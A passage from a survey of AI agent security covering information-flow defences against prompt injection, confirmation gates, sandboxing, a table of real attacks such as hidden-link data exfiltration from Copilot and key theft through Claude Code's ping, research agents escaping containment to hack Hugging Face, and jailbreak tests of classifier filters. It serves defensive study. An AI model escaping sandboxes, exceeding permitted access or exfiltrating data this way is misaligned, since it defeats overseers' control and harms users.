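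Randori does better because its planning model can *endorse* an untrusted value, which means declaring in the program that the value may be used for a particular purpose. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, the program can endorse the file's contents before any model has read them. Without endorsement, Randori's completion rate with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 64.6% to 54.2%. Endorsement also made possible both successful attacks on Randori. In each, the user told the agent to make the payment described in a text file whose contents the attacker had replaced.

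An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output by looking at it, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for that output before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, found that the developer therefore has to document the format of every tool's output in advance, which is a modest, one-time job. Separating planning from reading can also save some money, because reading a message is easier and a smaller model can do it. If that smaller model ran on the user's own computer, the company that provides the privileged model would never see the user's mail.

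### Labels in an ordinary agent loop

CaMeL requires a complete program at the start. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that instead lets the model choose one tool call at a time, as in the usual agent loop. FIDES uses information-flow control, which labels data by origin or secrecy and enforces rules on where the data may go.

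FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both may read the result. Suppose the user, Anna and Ben may read the contract, while the user and the stranger may read the stranger's email. A text based on both may go only to

$$\{\text{user}, \text{Anna}, \text{Ben}\} \cap \{\text{user}, \text{stranger}\} = \{\text{user}\}$$

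Before running a tool, ordinary software checks the labels. For an action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, one rule requires that the decision came from trusted data. Another rule concerns secrecy. If the people in $S$ may read the data and the call would send it to the people in $R$, the software requires

$$R \subseteq S$$

The secrecy rule alone would let an injection trigger an unwanted message to Anna, but the message could contain only what Anna is allowed to read. The trust rule alone would let private data leave only when a trusted request led to it, on the assumption that the user intended this.

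Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced its output, so the safe choice is to give the output the strictest combination of all the input labels. Once the stranger's email is in the context, everything the model produces afterwards is labelled untrusted, and the assistant can no longer send mail, even for an unrelated request. In a long session, almost every value ends up with every label, a problem known as label explosion.

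FIDES hides data only when reading it would make the context less trusted or more secret. The planning model can see a trusted date, for example, while the untrusted body of the email stays in a variable. When the planning model needs information from the hidden text, it can query an isolated model whose answers are restricted to a set of options. Suppose the user wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The isolated model returns yes or no, which the planning model reads. A second isolated query puts the date and participants into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without reading them.

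An answer chosen from $k$ options can carry at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. That is far too little to hold a planted instruction, but it may still be enough to do harm. If the question is whether to pay an invoice, the attacker only needs the answer to be "yes".

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that secret data cannot flow directly to people who aren't allowed to read it. Those people may still infer something from what the agent does. If the agent writes to a supplier only when the company's balance is high, the supplier learns something about the balance from receiving the message. Costa and colleagues accepted this because preventing it would essentially mean banning public actions after the agent has read anything secret.

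They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. With policies, none succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES, once the researchers had excluded cases that they judged the benchmark to have scored wrongly. The improvement from hiding data shows up in the tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
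|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With its policies enabled, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average, and 16 points more with the stronger model o1. It did worse on travel tasks, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. The security result is somewhat overstated, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company labelling its own data has to guess where attacks will arrive.

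*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to make labels spread less. Researchers could estimate how much information an output contains from each input, remove or alter an input to see whether the agent's actions change, or trace each input's influence inside the model. All three would probably rely on measurements of a model's behaviour, so a developer would have to show that those measurements hold for inputs an attacker designs. Costa and colleagues mention a safer method, which finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone. The final text then comes from a smaller set of inputs, although the discarded messages may have affected which ones the method kept.

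### Six design patterns

CaMeL belongs to a family of designs that researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations collected in 2025. Willison (2025) summarises their paper in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The designs share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Each pattern achieves this by making some tasks impossible, and the last column of the table gives examples for an office assistant.

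| Pattern | How it works | A task it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses actions but never sees their results | Answering a question about an email |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Doing whatever Anna's email asks for |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Finding contradictions between two contracts |
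| Dual model | A model without tools reads outside text, and the planner handles only variables | Choosing the next tool from a free-text description of a problem |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, and an interpreter tracks the data, as in CaMeL | Repairing software when each error determines the next step |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Adapting the reply to a detail in the user's message |

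The patterns also leave different things for an attacker to corrupt. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to John, fixing the plan in advance prevents a malicious calendar entry from changing the recipient, but the entry can still change the text John receives. Map-reduce limits the damage from each document. If a separate model decides whether each file is an invoice, a malicious file can still be wrongly sent to the accounts department, but it can't affect the decision about any other file.

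Context minimisation protects against a malicious user rather than a malicious document. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and include an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's message from the context and writes the reply from the query results. This works only if the results contain none of the customer's wording.

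Strict formats make it harder for an instruction to pass between models, but may not prevent it. The 2025 paper suggests a programming agent could work from a bare list of a library's functions instead of its documentation, with names limited to 30 characters. Willison doubts this is short enough, since an attacker could choose a function name that reads like an instruction to delete files.

### Asking the user first

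A confirmation gate stops a risky action until the user approves it. It can allow tasks that the other designs rule out, because the user can make judgements that aren't written into any policy. It can't help with work that has to continue while the user is away, such as overnight, and its protection depends on how well the user evaluates each prompt.

Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Two years later he gave the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. The mail assistant's user might check the address carefully the first time, but probably won't by the fortieth prompt of the day. A developer can therefore make a gate more effective by prompting less often, for example only when an outside message supplied the recipient's address.

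A gate also has to cover every action that could do harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but its developers had exempted `ping`, which tests a network connection. A malicious instruction in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and ping an address that contained them. When the computer looked up the address, it sent the keys to the attacker.

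The approval must be something that neither the model nor the attacker can write, such as a recorded click by the user. In AISI's simulation, Astra sometimes mistook an automated reply for approval. Software that checks for a recorded click would not have accepted that reply.

### The same score from two kinds of defence

In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) tested a confirmation gate of this kind as part of a larger comparison. The paper is a small preprint by a single author, who also built the test environment, the defences and most of the attacks. It is useful mainly because it separates a defence's score from the reason for it.

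Yin compared two pairs of defences. The structural pair was a gate that required a confirmation recorded by the platform, and a check on each tool call's arguments, for example against a list of permitted recipients. The behavioural pair was a prompt telling the model to ignore outside instructions, and a filter for suspicious keywords. The tests used 30 harmful scenarios, each with 12 versions of the attack, and 20 harmless scenarios. The main model was DeepSeek-chat.

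| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 100% |
| Structural pair | 0% | 100% |
| Behavioural pair | 0% | 0% |

With the structural pair, the model still proposed the harmful action in about half of the attacks, and the gate blocked it every time. With the behavioural pair, the model proposed it in 23% of the attacks, mostly without filling in the details the tool needed. That stopped the attacks, but the pair also blocked every harmless action. Both pairs also stopped every attack when tested with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

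By the $3/n$ rule, 360 attacks without a success are consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.8% for either pair, even if the attacks were a random sample. The gate deserves more trust because its refusal doesn't depend on what the attacker writes. Yin predicts that a stronger attack would break the behavioural pair, but found no such attack in this environment, even with attackers who knew the defence.

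AgentDojo's banking tasks provided a partial test. Attacks succeeded in 4.3% of 576 cases with no defence, 1.9% with the behavioural pair, which no longer blocked every attack, and 0.5% with the structural pair. The agent completed 86.6% of tasks with no defence, 87.7% with the behavioural pair and 79.7% with the structural pair. The structural pair therefore reduced successful attacks compared with no defence, but it also moderately reduced task completion, and its advantage over the behavioural pair in stopping attacks could be due to chance.

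The 0.5% consists of three successful attacks, all of which changed the user's password. Yin's software checked the recipient of each risky action against a list of permitted accounts. A password change has no recipient, so the software let it through. The software also looked for an email's recipient in a field called `recipient`, while AgentDojo's mail tool uses `recipients`, so the list never applied to email. Because ordinary software is predictable, it repeats programming oversights like these whenever the same case arises.

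Better programming wouldn't fix the problem in one banking task, where the user legitimately asks the agent to pay a new landlord whose account number the benchmark's attacker also uses. If the list includes the account, the attacks succeed, and if it doesn't, the user can't pay the rent. On AgentDojo's travel, office and Slack tasks, where legitimate recipients are harder to list in advance, the structural pair did not do significantly better than no defence.

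### False data in a permitted action

The architectures described so far stop an outsider from choosing the action, but they do much less against false information in an action the user requested. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay Joe back for flowers he bought at a particular shop. The agent has to look up the price, and a malicious web page can list one that is far too high. CaMeL's policy for payments in AgentDojo checks the recipient but not the amount, so it would allow the transfer.

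Both successful attacks on Randori worked the same way. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers considered this kind of payment outside their threat model. A label can show that an instruction came from a file, but it gives the system no reason to refuse if the user has said to pay whatever the file specifies. To prevent these attacks, the system would have to either judge whether the file's content is plausible or block every payment based on a file.

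Xiang and colleagues suggest having a model write a small checking program for each step. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue from a web page, the program could accept only a number from the right cell of the page's results table. This stops an attacker who can only add a comment to the page, but not one who controls the table.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using digital signatures so that an agent could trust documentation signed by a library's maintainer more than a random web page. A signature shows who wrote a text, but not whether the text is correct. For the mail assistant, it would expose a stranger pretending to be Anna, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had broken into Anna's account.

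### Turning a request into a policy

CaMeL and FIDES enforce policies that someone has to write and maintain. CaMeL's payment policy requires that the recipient come from the user's request and be allowed to see all the details of the payment. This is reasonable for the benchmark, but it blocks an ordinary payment when the user writes "Please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com" and the account number is on the attached invoice.

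Writing a new policy for each request is better, but the necessary details may not be known yet. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the channels named in Bob's message. The ideal policy would let the agent invite only that colleague and add her only to those channels. At the start, only Bob knows which channels those are, so the agent has to read his message to find out.

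*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes translating requests into formal policies and verifying the translation. A translation is correct if the policy permits the same actions as the request in every situation the agent can reach. Researchers would first have to define terms such as "sensitive" for the specific system. They would then have to find forms of request and policy that software can compare reliably, and limit how far a policy may depart from the request, including when the request changes. Any automatic comparison could still sometimes be wrong because ordinary language is ambiguous.

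Xiang and colleagues propose letting a language model approve some new permissions while the agent works, based on structured inputs that exclude the outside text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that this makes the model part of the trusted computing base, even though it has no precise specification that anyone could verify.

The two proposals are closer than they first appear, since under both, a policy may not match what the user meant. A written policy still has an advantage over a model's case-by-case decisions, because a person can read it before the model acts. An administrator can also tighten it without accidentally allowing something it used to forbid, which retraining a model can't guarantee.

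### Instructions found along the way

Some tasks need a plan that can change, because no single sequence of actions works whatever the data contains. Costa and colleagues call these tasks data-dependent. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks are data-dependent, compared with over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating the two models does not solve the problem when the untrusted data itself specifies the sequence of actions.

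Xiang and colleagues describe a routine task in which an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot them. The service has moved to a new address, so the planned call fails, and a fixed program can only repeat the failed call. The privileged model could include a branch for this error, but it can't cover every possible error. An attacker who can cause errors could also choose which branch runs.

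Randori handles some of these failures by having the agent run its program in an artificial environment and repair the mistakes it finds there before it touches real data. The error messages come from a trusted simulation, so an attacker cannot use them to influence the repairs. This works for bugs in the program but not for a change in the outside world that the simulation lacks, such as the billing service's new address.

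For changes like that, Xiang and colleagues propose separating recognizing an instruction from deciding to follow it. The model first writes out every instruction it intends to follow. Ordinary software then searches the context for each one to find where it came from. In the strictest mode, the software rejects any instruction that came from outside. In a more permissive mode, it asks the user. To reduce the number of questions, the model can also predict, before opening a source, whether that source should contain instructions. For example, it would expect them in a software manual but not in a restaurant review.

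Like CaMeL, this would block the stranger's line when the user asks for a summary, but it would still let an agent follow a manual. The first step is the weak point, because the software can't check an instruction that the model follows without writing it out. Xiang and colleagues reply that a request to keep an instruction secret is itself an instruction the model should write out, though they offer this as a hypothesis to test.

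Another approach lets an agent follow new instructions but gives them less power. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares such instructions to the code that a web page loads from other sites, which browsers run with restricted permissions. For example, an agent could be blocked from reading the user's mail while it follows the steps in a manual. A browser can identify which site a piece of code came from, but the origin of an instruction is harder to establish once a model has mixed it with other text.

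Restricting an agent's permissions also doesn't establish what the user would want. Suppose a developer asks an agent to reproduce a bug, and the bug report says to download and run a program from an unfamiliar site. The step is relevant to the task, and human developers routinely follow such steps, but it may install malware. Xiang and colleagues think that even a perfect model would sometimes have to ask the user, because the developer's request conflicts with a rule against running unknown code.

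## Sandboxes, permissions and network limits

If the developer's agent runs the program from the bug report and it turns out to be malware, the damage depends on what the program can reach. On the developer's laptop, it can read saved passwords and send them anywhere. On a machine that holds only a copy of the project and has no internet connection, it can do little more than ruin the copy. Containment means setting such limits in advance, assuming that the model will sooner or later do the wrong thing.

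Isolation limits what the agent's programs can access. The lightest form is a process sandbox, in which the operating system refuses certain requests from a program, such as writing outside one folder. A container gives the program its own view of files and network but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes it over still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine.

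Suppose a company runs the mail assistant in a virtual machine. This protects the user's laptop if a malicious attachment exploits a bug in the software that opens it, but it doesn't stop the assistant from forwarding the contract, because forwarding a file doesn't require escaping the virtual machine.

File and credential permissions help more. The company can keep the contracts folder out of the virtual machine until the user asks about a contract. It can also give the assistant a credential that lets it read mail and save drafts but not send mail. At worst, the stranger's instruction then results in an unsent draft. The company can also keep the password outside the virtual machine, in a program that adds it to each permitted request. An attacker can't get the assistant to reveal a password it never receives, but can still misuse the account through that program while the session lasts.

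Outbound network rules limit where data can go. Usually a proxy, a program that all traffic has to pass through, checks each destination against a list of approved ones. If the list contains only the company's mail server, the assistant's code can't upload the contract to a stranger's website. But the mail server delivers to any address, so the most important outbound rule for this assistant is a restriction on recipients, which the mail server or the send-mail tool has to enforce.

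### What held and what broke at Anthropic

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, covers three agent products. In claude.ai, the chat product, code runs in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files disappear after the session. This keeps the agent off the user's computer, but it also means the agent can't reach files there that the user wants it to work on.

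Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine. It originally asked for approval before every write, command and network connection, and users approved about 93% of the prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention the more prompts they saw. Anthropic then added a process sandbox that lets the agent read files and write in the project folder but blocks the network by default. The number of prompts fell by 84%.

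The third product, Claude Cowork, is for office work. Anthropic didn't expect Cowork users to judge technical commands, so it put the agent in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user selects. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a limited token for each session.

In a February 2026 test, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training Claude to resist planted instructions did not help, because this instruction came from the user. A network rule blocking unknown servers would have blocked all 24 transfers, regardless of who wrote the prompt.

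Network rules fail, however, when an approved destination can pass data on. Cowork's proxy had to allow traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product can't work without them. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained the key to an attacker's Anthropic account and instructions to upload the user's other files to that account. Claude followed the instructions, and the proxy let the files through because Anthropic's address was approved. Anthropic now uses a proxy that also checks whether each request carries the session's own token. The company concluded that approving a domain means approving everything a program can do there.

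Some of Claude Code's checks started too late. Outsiders reported three vulnerabilities that took effect before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. In the simplest case, Claude Code ran a command from a settings file in the folder during start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

Anthropic reports that the standard components held in all three products. These were hypervisors, containers and filters on requests to the kernel, which attackers have been testing for years. The failures were in software that Anthropic had written around them. This is a good reason for other developers to write as little of their own containment software as possible. It is weaker evidence that the standard components are secure, because Anthropic can report only the failures it knows about.

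Isolation also made Cowork harder to run. Customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators had to rely on logs retrieved afterwards. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine, and only the code that the agent executes still runs inside it. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, but the loop now runs directly on the user's computer, so a bug in how it handles the model's output could do more damage.

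### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies eleven attacks on agents by the security principles they broke. The five principles are least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance (an attacker can't alter the trusted computing base), secure information flow (secrets don't reach anyone who shouldn't have them) and allowance for human error, which the paper calls the "human weak link".

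The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot is the closest to the mail assistant's situation. An attacker sent the user a message containing a hidden prompt. When the user asked Copilot for a summary, Copilot followed the prompt and searched for sensitive information, such as the contents of other emails. It encoded what it found in invisible characters and put them in the address of a harmless-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker.

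Copilot broke least privilege because it could search far more than the one message it had to summarise. It broke complete mediation because nothing checked whether the user had authorised the extra searches, and it broke secure information flow because private data ended up in a link to an outside site. A network rule that covered only Copilot would not have stopped the leak, because the user's click sent the data. The paper recommends removing hidden data from links and asking for approval before the agent reads anything sensitive. It calls these defences incomplete, partly because nobody can list every safe web address.

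All eleven attacks broke secure information flow. The table shows which other principles the paper's classification lists for each.

| Target | What the attack did | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private data in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, first attack | Put the agent's files on a public web server | Least privilege |
| Devin, second attack | Sent secret keys to the attacker | Least privilege |
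| Cursor | Leaked keys after the agent read a malicious work ticket | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Sent keys out through a permitted command | Least privilege |
| Agents that control a screen | Got the agent to paste and run a malicious command | Least privilege, human weak link |
| ChatGPT's macOS app | Planted a lasting instruction in memory | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | Got the agent to change its own permission settings | Tamper resistance |
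| DeepSeek | Took over the user's account | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools | Sent control codes to the user's terminal | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copied personal data from one website to another | Human weak link |

Least privilege comes next, with six attacks. These counts are rough because, according to the paper's own text, the ChatGPT attack also broke least privilege and the Cursor attack also broke complete mediation and tamper resistance. The sample is also narrow. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose site Embrace the Red is among the paper's affiliations, and most of them steal data. Attacks that delete files or make payments might produce a different ranking.

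ChatGPT Operator copied the personal data from a website it was already logged in to, so a rule about which sites it could open would have prevented this only by blocking a site the user wanted it to use. Amp could edit the file that listed which commands it was allowed to run without approval. Its developers could have prevented the attack that exploited this by storing the file where the agent couldn't write.

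### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container, and network controls blocked direct connections to the internet. Agents could install software only through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. A tool monitored the network for suspicious activity.

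The evaluation ran without several safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. The company had left the cyber classifiers off to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the evaluation lacked the usual system prompts and the automatic review of the agents' actions. The monitors that read models' written reasoning weren't running either.

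The agents got out by exploiting flaws in the package service, which had its own internet access and could make requests on their behalf. They went to Hugging Face to look for the answers to their tasks. There they ran code on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

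The agents did little damage at Hugging Face compared with the access they gained. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the tests. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

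*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three security principles that failed. Complete mediation failed because the network controls blocked the agents' direct connections but not the requests the package service made for them. Secure information flow failed because agents in separate containers could leave messages for one another in the service. Least privilege failed because access meant for installing packages turned into access to the whole internet.

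By the paper's definitions, the other two principles also failed. The package service helped keep the agents offline, so it was part of the trusted computing base, but the agents gained administrator control of it. People also missed several chances to stop them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent posting messages in the service and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised an alert and investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. When the agents' traffic brought the service down on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, added restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) also criticises OpenAI for leaving a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel unpatched for weeks.

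The missing model-level safeguards would probably have helped a great deal. OpenAI later found that its production system prompt and agent software can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But the evaluation has 898 tasks. If one run in ten had compromised infrastructure without these safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would lower that to one in a thousand. Running every task once would still have about a 59% chance of producing at least one compromise, assuming independent runs. A single compromise could be enough, because the agents shared what they discovered.

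OpenAI stopped the evaluation, locked away the research model's weights, removed the package service from the research environment and paused some of its training. On 20 September, another research model exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

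California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the allegations.

OpenAI has since built a central off switch. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the software running a model must get permission from this system before returning an answer. A stop order takes effect within 35 seconds. If the system fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers. The decision to stop a model may still depend on another model detecting the problem, but carrying it out doesn't depend on the cooperation of the model being stopped.

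### Whether capable models will defeat any containment

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses the objection, citing Green's essay, that if agents keep getting better at finding flaws, they will eventually find one in whatever confines them. The July agents found previously unknown flaws both in the package service and at Hugging Face. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi similarly argues that catching each escape attempt can't be a lasting solution as models improve, and that a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching the latest problem without addressing the cause.

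The paper replies that the incident shows incomplete mediation, which doesn't make containment futile. OpenAI had restricted direct connections but left an indirect one. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), a security engineer's analysis, calls the arrangement bad design. Every agent could reach the same networked component, in an environment not built to run hostile code. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise blames a single piece of shared infrastructure with more access than it needed.

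This reply could become impossible to refute, because after any escape an investigator can identify the path the agent took and say that the designers should have put a check on it. The reply is meaningful only if some evidence could count against it. The clearest such evidence would be agents repeatedly escaping from systems whose designers had identified every path in advance and put a check on each one, because the agents would then be defeating the checks themselves.

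The July incident contains some evidence for each side. On 9 July, two agents separately broke out of their containers and took full control of the virtual machines around them, so the isolation itself failed. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, but the network controls blocked it, and it got out only through the package service. The network controls therefore worked on the path they covered, as the paper's reply would predict. But the flaws in the package service were unknown at the time. Even designers who had identified the service as a risk would have had to find those flaws before the agents did, or do without the service.

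The September escape also fits the reply, since it used an overlooked path. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* distinguishes incidents in which models exploited vulnerabilities from those in which configuration errors left a route open, as in Claude's breaches of three organisations. Better administration can prevent the second kind however capable the model is. Less reassuringly, OpenAI overlooked another path two months after the first incident, when it had good reason to look for one.

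OpenAI's own tests are more serious evidence against the reply. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its new containment. It reports that they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Virtual machines were among the standard components that held in Anthropic's products, possibly because nobody had attacked them as hard there. OpenAI was looking for flaws to fix, so these results don't show that the repaired version will fail, but they weaken the idea that standard components are safe from capable models.

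### How much software anyone can check

The paper's reply depends on a trusted computing base that works correctly, which is harder to ensure as the base grows. Suppose the base has $k$ components, each with an independent chance $q$ of containing a flaw that the agent can find and use. If any one such flaw is enough to escape, the chance of escape is $1 - (1-q)^k$, the same formula as for repeated attacks. With $q = 5\%$, that chance is 14% for three components and 64% for twenty. If a better model raises $q$ to 20%, the chance of escape rises to 49% for three and 99% for twenty. These numbers are only illustrative, because real components aren't independent and many escapes need several flaws in a row. More capable agents do raise $q$ for the same software, as the objection says, but designers can lower $k$ by leaving components out and lower $q$ by checking the rest more carefully.

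The most thorough check is a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. In 2009, after years of work, researchers completed such a proof for seL4, a small kernel of about 8,700 lines of code. The Linux kernel, which ordinary Linux containers share with their host, has tens of millions of lines. Better tools may make it possible to prove larger programs correct, but for now a company that uses Linux or a general-purpose package service has to rely on testing, which can't establish that no flaw remains. Even a proof shows only that the software meets its specification. A correct proxy would still have let Cowork's files reach the attacker's account, because its rule was to check only the address.

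*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that validation is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. This is a significant limitation, because most useful agents need such services. A package service has to read many file formats, handle accounts and fetch software from outside, and each function adds code that a hostile agent can attack.

### OpenAI's conclusion

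OpenAI set out its position in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. According to IT之家, the company concluded that the Hugging Face incident shows companies can't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now combines containment with other safeguards, including alignment training and monitoring.

This is compatible with most of the paper, which doesn't dismiss model-level defences. Horatau also notes that designers of modern sandboxes already assume that an attacker will eventually break them. But the paper calls for security that holds even if the model is hostile. OpenAI's conclusion suggests that the company doesn't expect containment alone to achieve this for its most capable models, and needs the models' dispositions to make an attack on the sandbox less likely.

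OpenAI also cut the models off from the internet when training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider. This is safer than filtering the connection through a proxy, whose rules must all be right. But the company can't do the same for models that its employees use, because those models may need the web, the company's Slack messages and its code. IT之家 reports that OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring for them.

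Similarly, a company can cut the mail assistant off from the web, but the assistant still has to read messages from strangers and send messages to clients.

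## Learned filters, and when stacked layers fail together

The company could have that mail checked by a learned filter, a trained model that screens another model's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. One filter might remove the stranger's message before the assistant reads it, and another might stop an outgoing email with the contract attached. Unlike a list of approved recipients, which can only compare addresses, a filter can block a message based on its content.

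### How Anthropic builds its filters

Anthropic has described in detail a set of filters meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents the first version. The researchers begin with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For example, it lists explaining high-school chemistry as harmless and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful. A model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for each category, which produces many labelled examples. The researchers vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add ordinary requests so the filters learn what to let through.

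They use these examples to fine-tune two Claude models as filters. The input filter reads the prompt before the guarded model answers. The output filter reads the answer as the model writes it, since users expect to see the words appear one by one. After each token $k$, it estimates the probability $p_k$ that the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer of $T$ tokens, training minimises

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left[\,y\log p_k + (1-y)\log(1-p_k)\,\right]$$

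where $y$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. (The full loss has another term, which keeps the filter good at predicting text.) The system cuts the answer off as soon as $p_k$ passes a threshold.

Lowering a filter's threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless conversations. Anthropic's prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any product. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the model's refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running it. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

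In a bounty programme for the prototype filter, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden question. No reported jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The test favoured the filter, though, because the prototype refused almost half of all requests, which made it hard to get past.

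A public demo in February 2025 went less well. According to Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could get past the first design by disguising harmful content so that neither filter recognised it. The disguises also made the guarded model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with another.

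The new design replaces the two filters with an exchange filter, which reads each answer together with the request. Running a fairly large model over every answer is expensive, so the researchers put a cheaper filter in front of it and passed on only the exchanges that the cheap one flagged. They then made the cheap filter almost free. While a model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results:

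$$s_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations at token $t$, and a high score $s_t$ suggests harmful content. The guarded model computes these activations anyway. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a filter built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system decides on those exchanges using a weighted average of the probe's and the filter's scores.

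| System | High-risk attacks found | Attack queries | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then exchange filter | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A high-risk attack is one that gets at least half of the unguarded detail on more than five of the eight target questions. The savings in computing are large and easy to measure, but the gain in resistance is less certain because the final system's rate is based on a single high-risk attack. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 such attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The bounty results also understate what experts can do. Cunningham and colleagues mention that skilled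 testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The refusal figures need some care too. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own newer build of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

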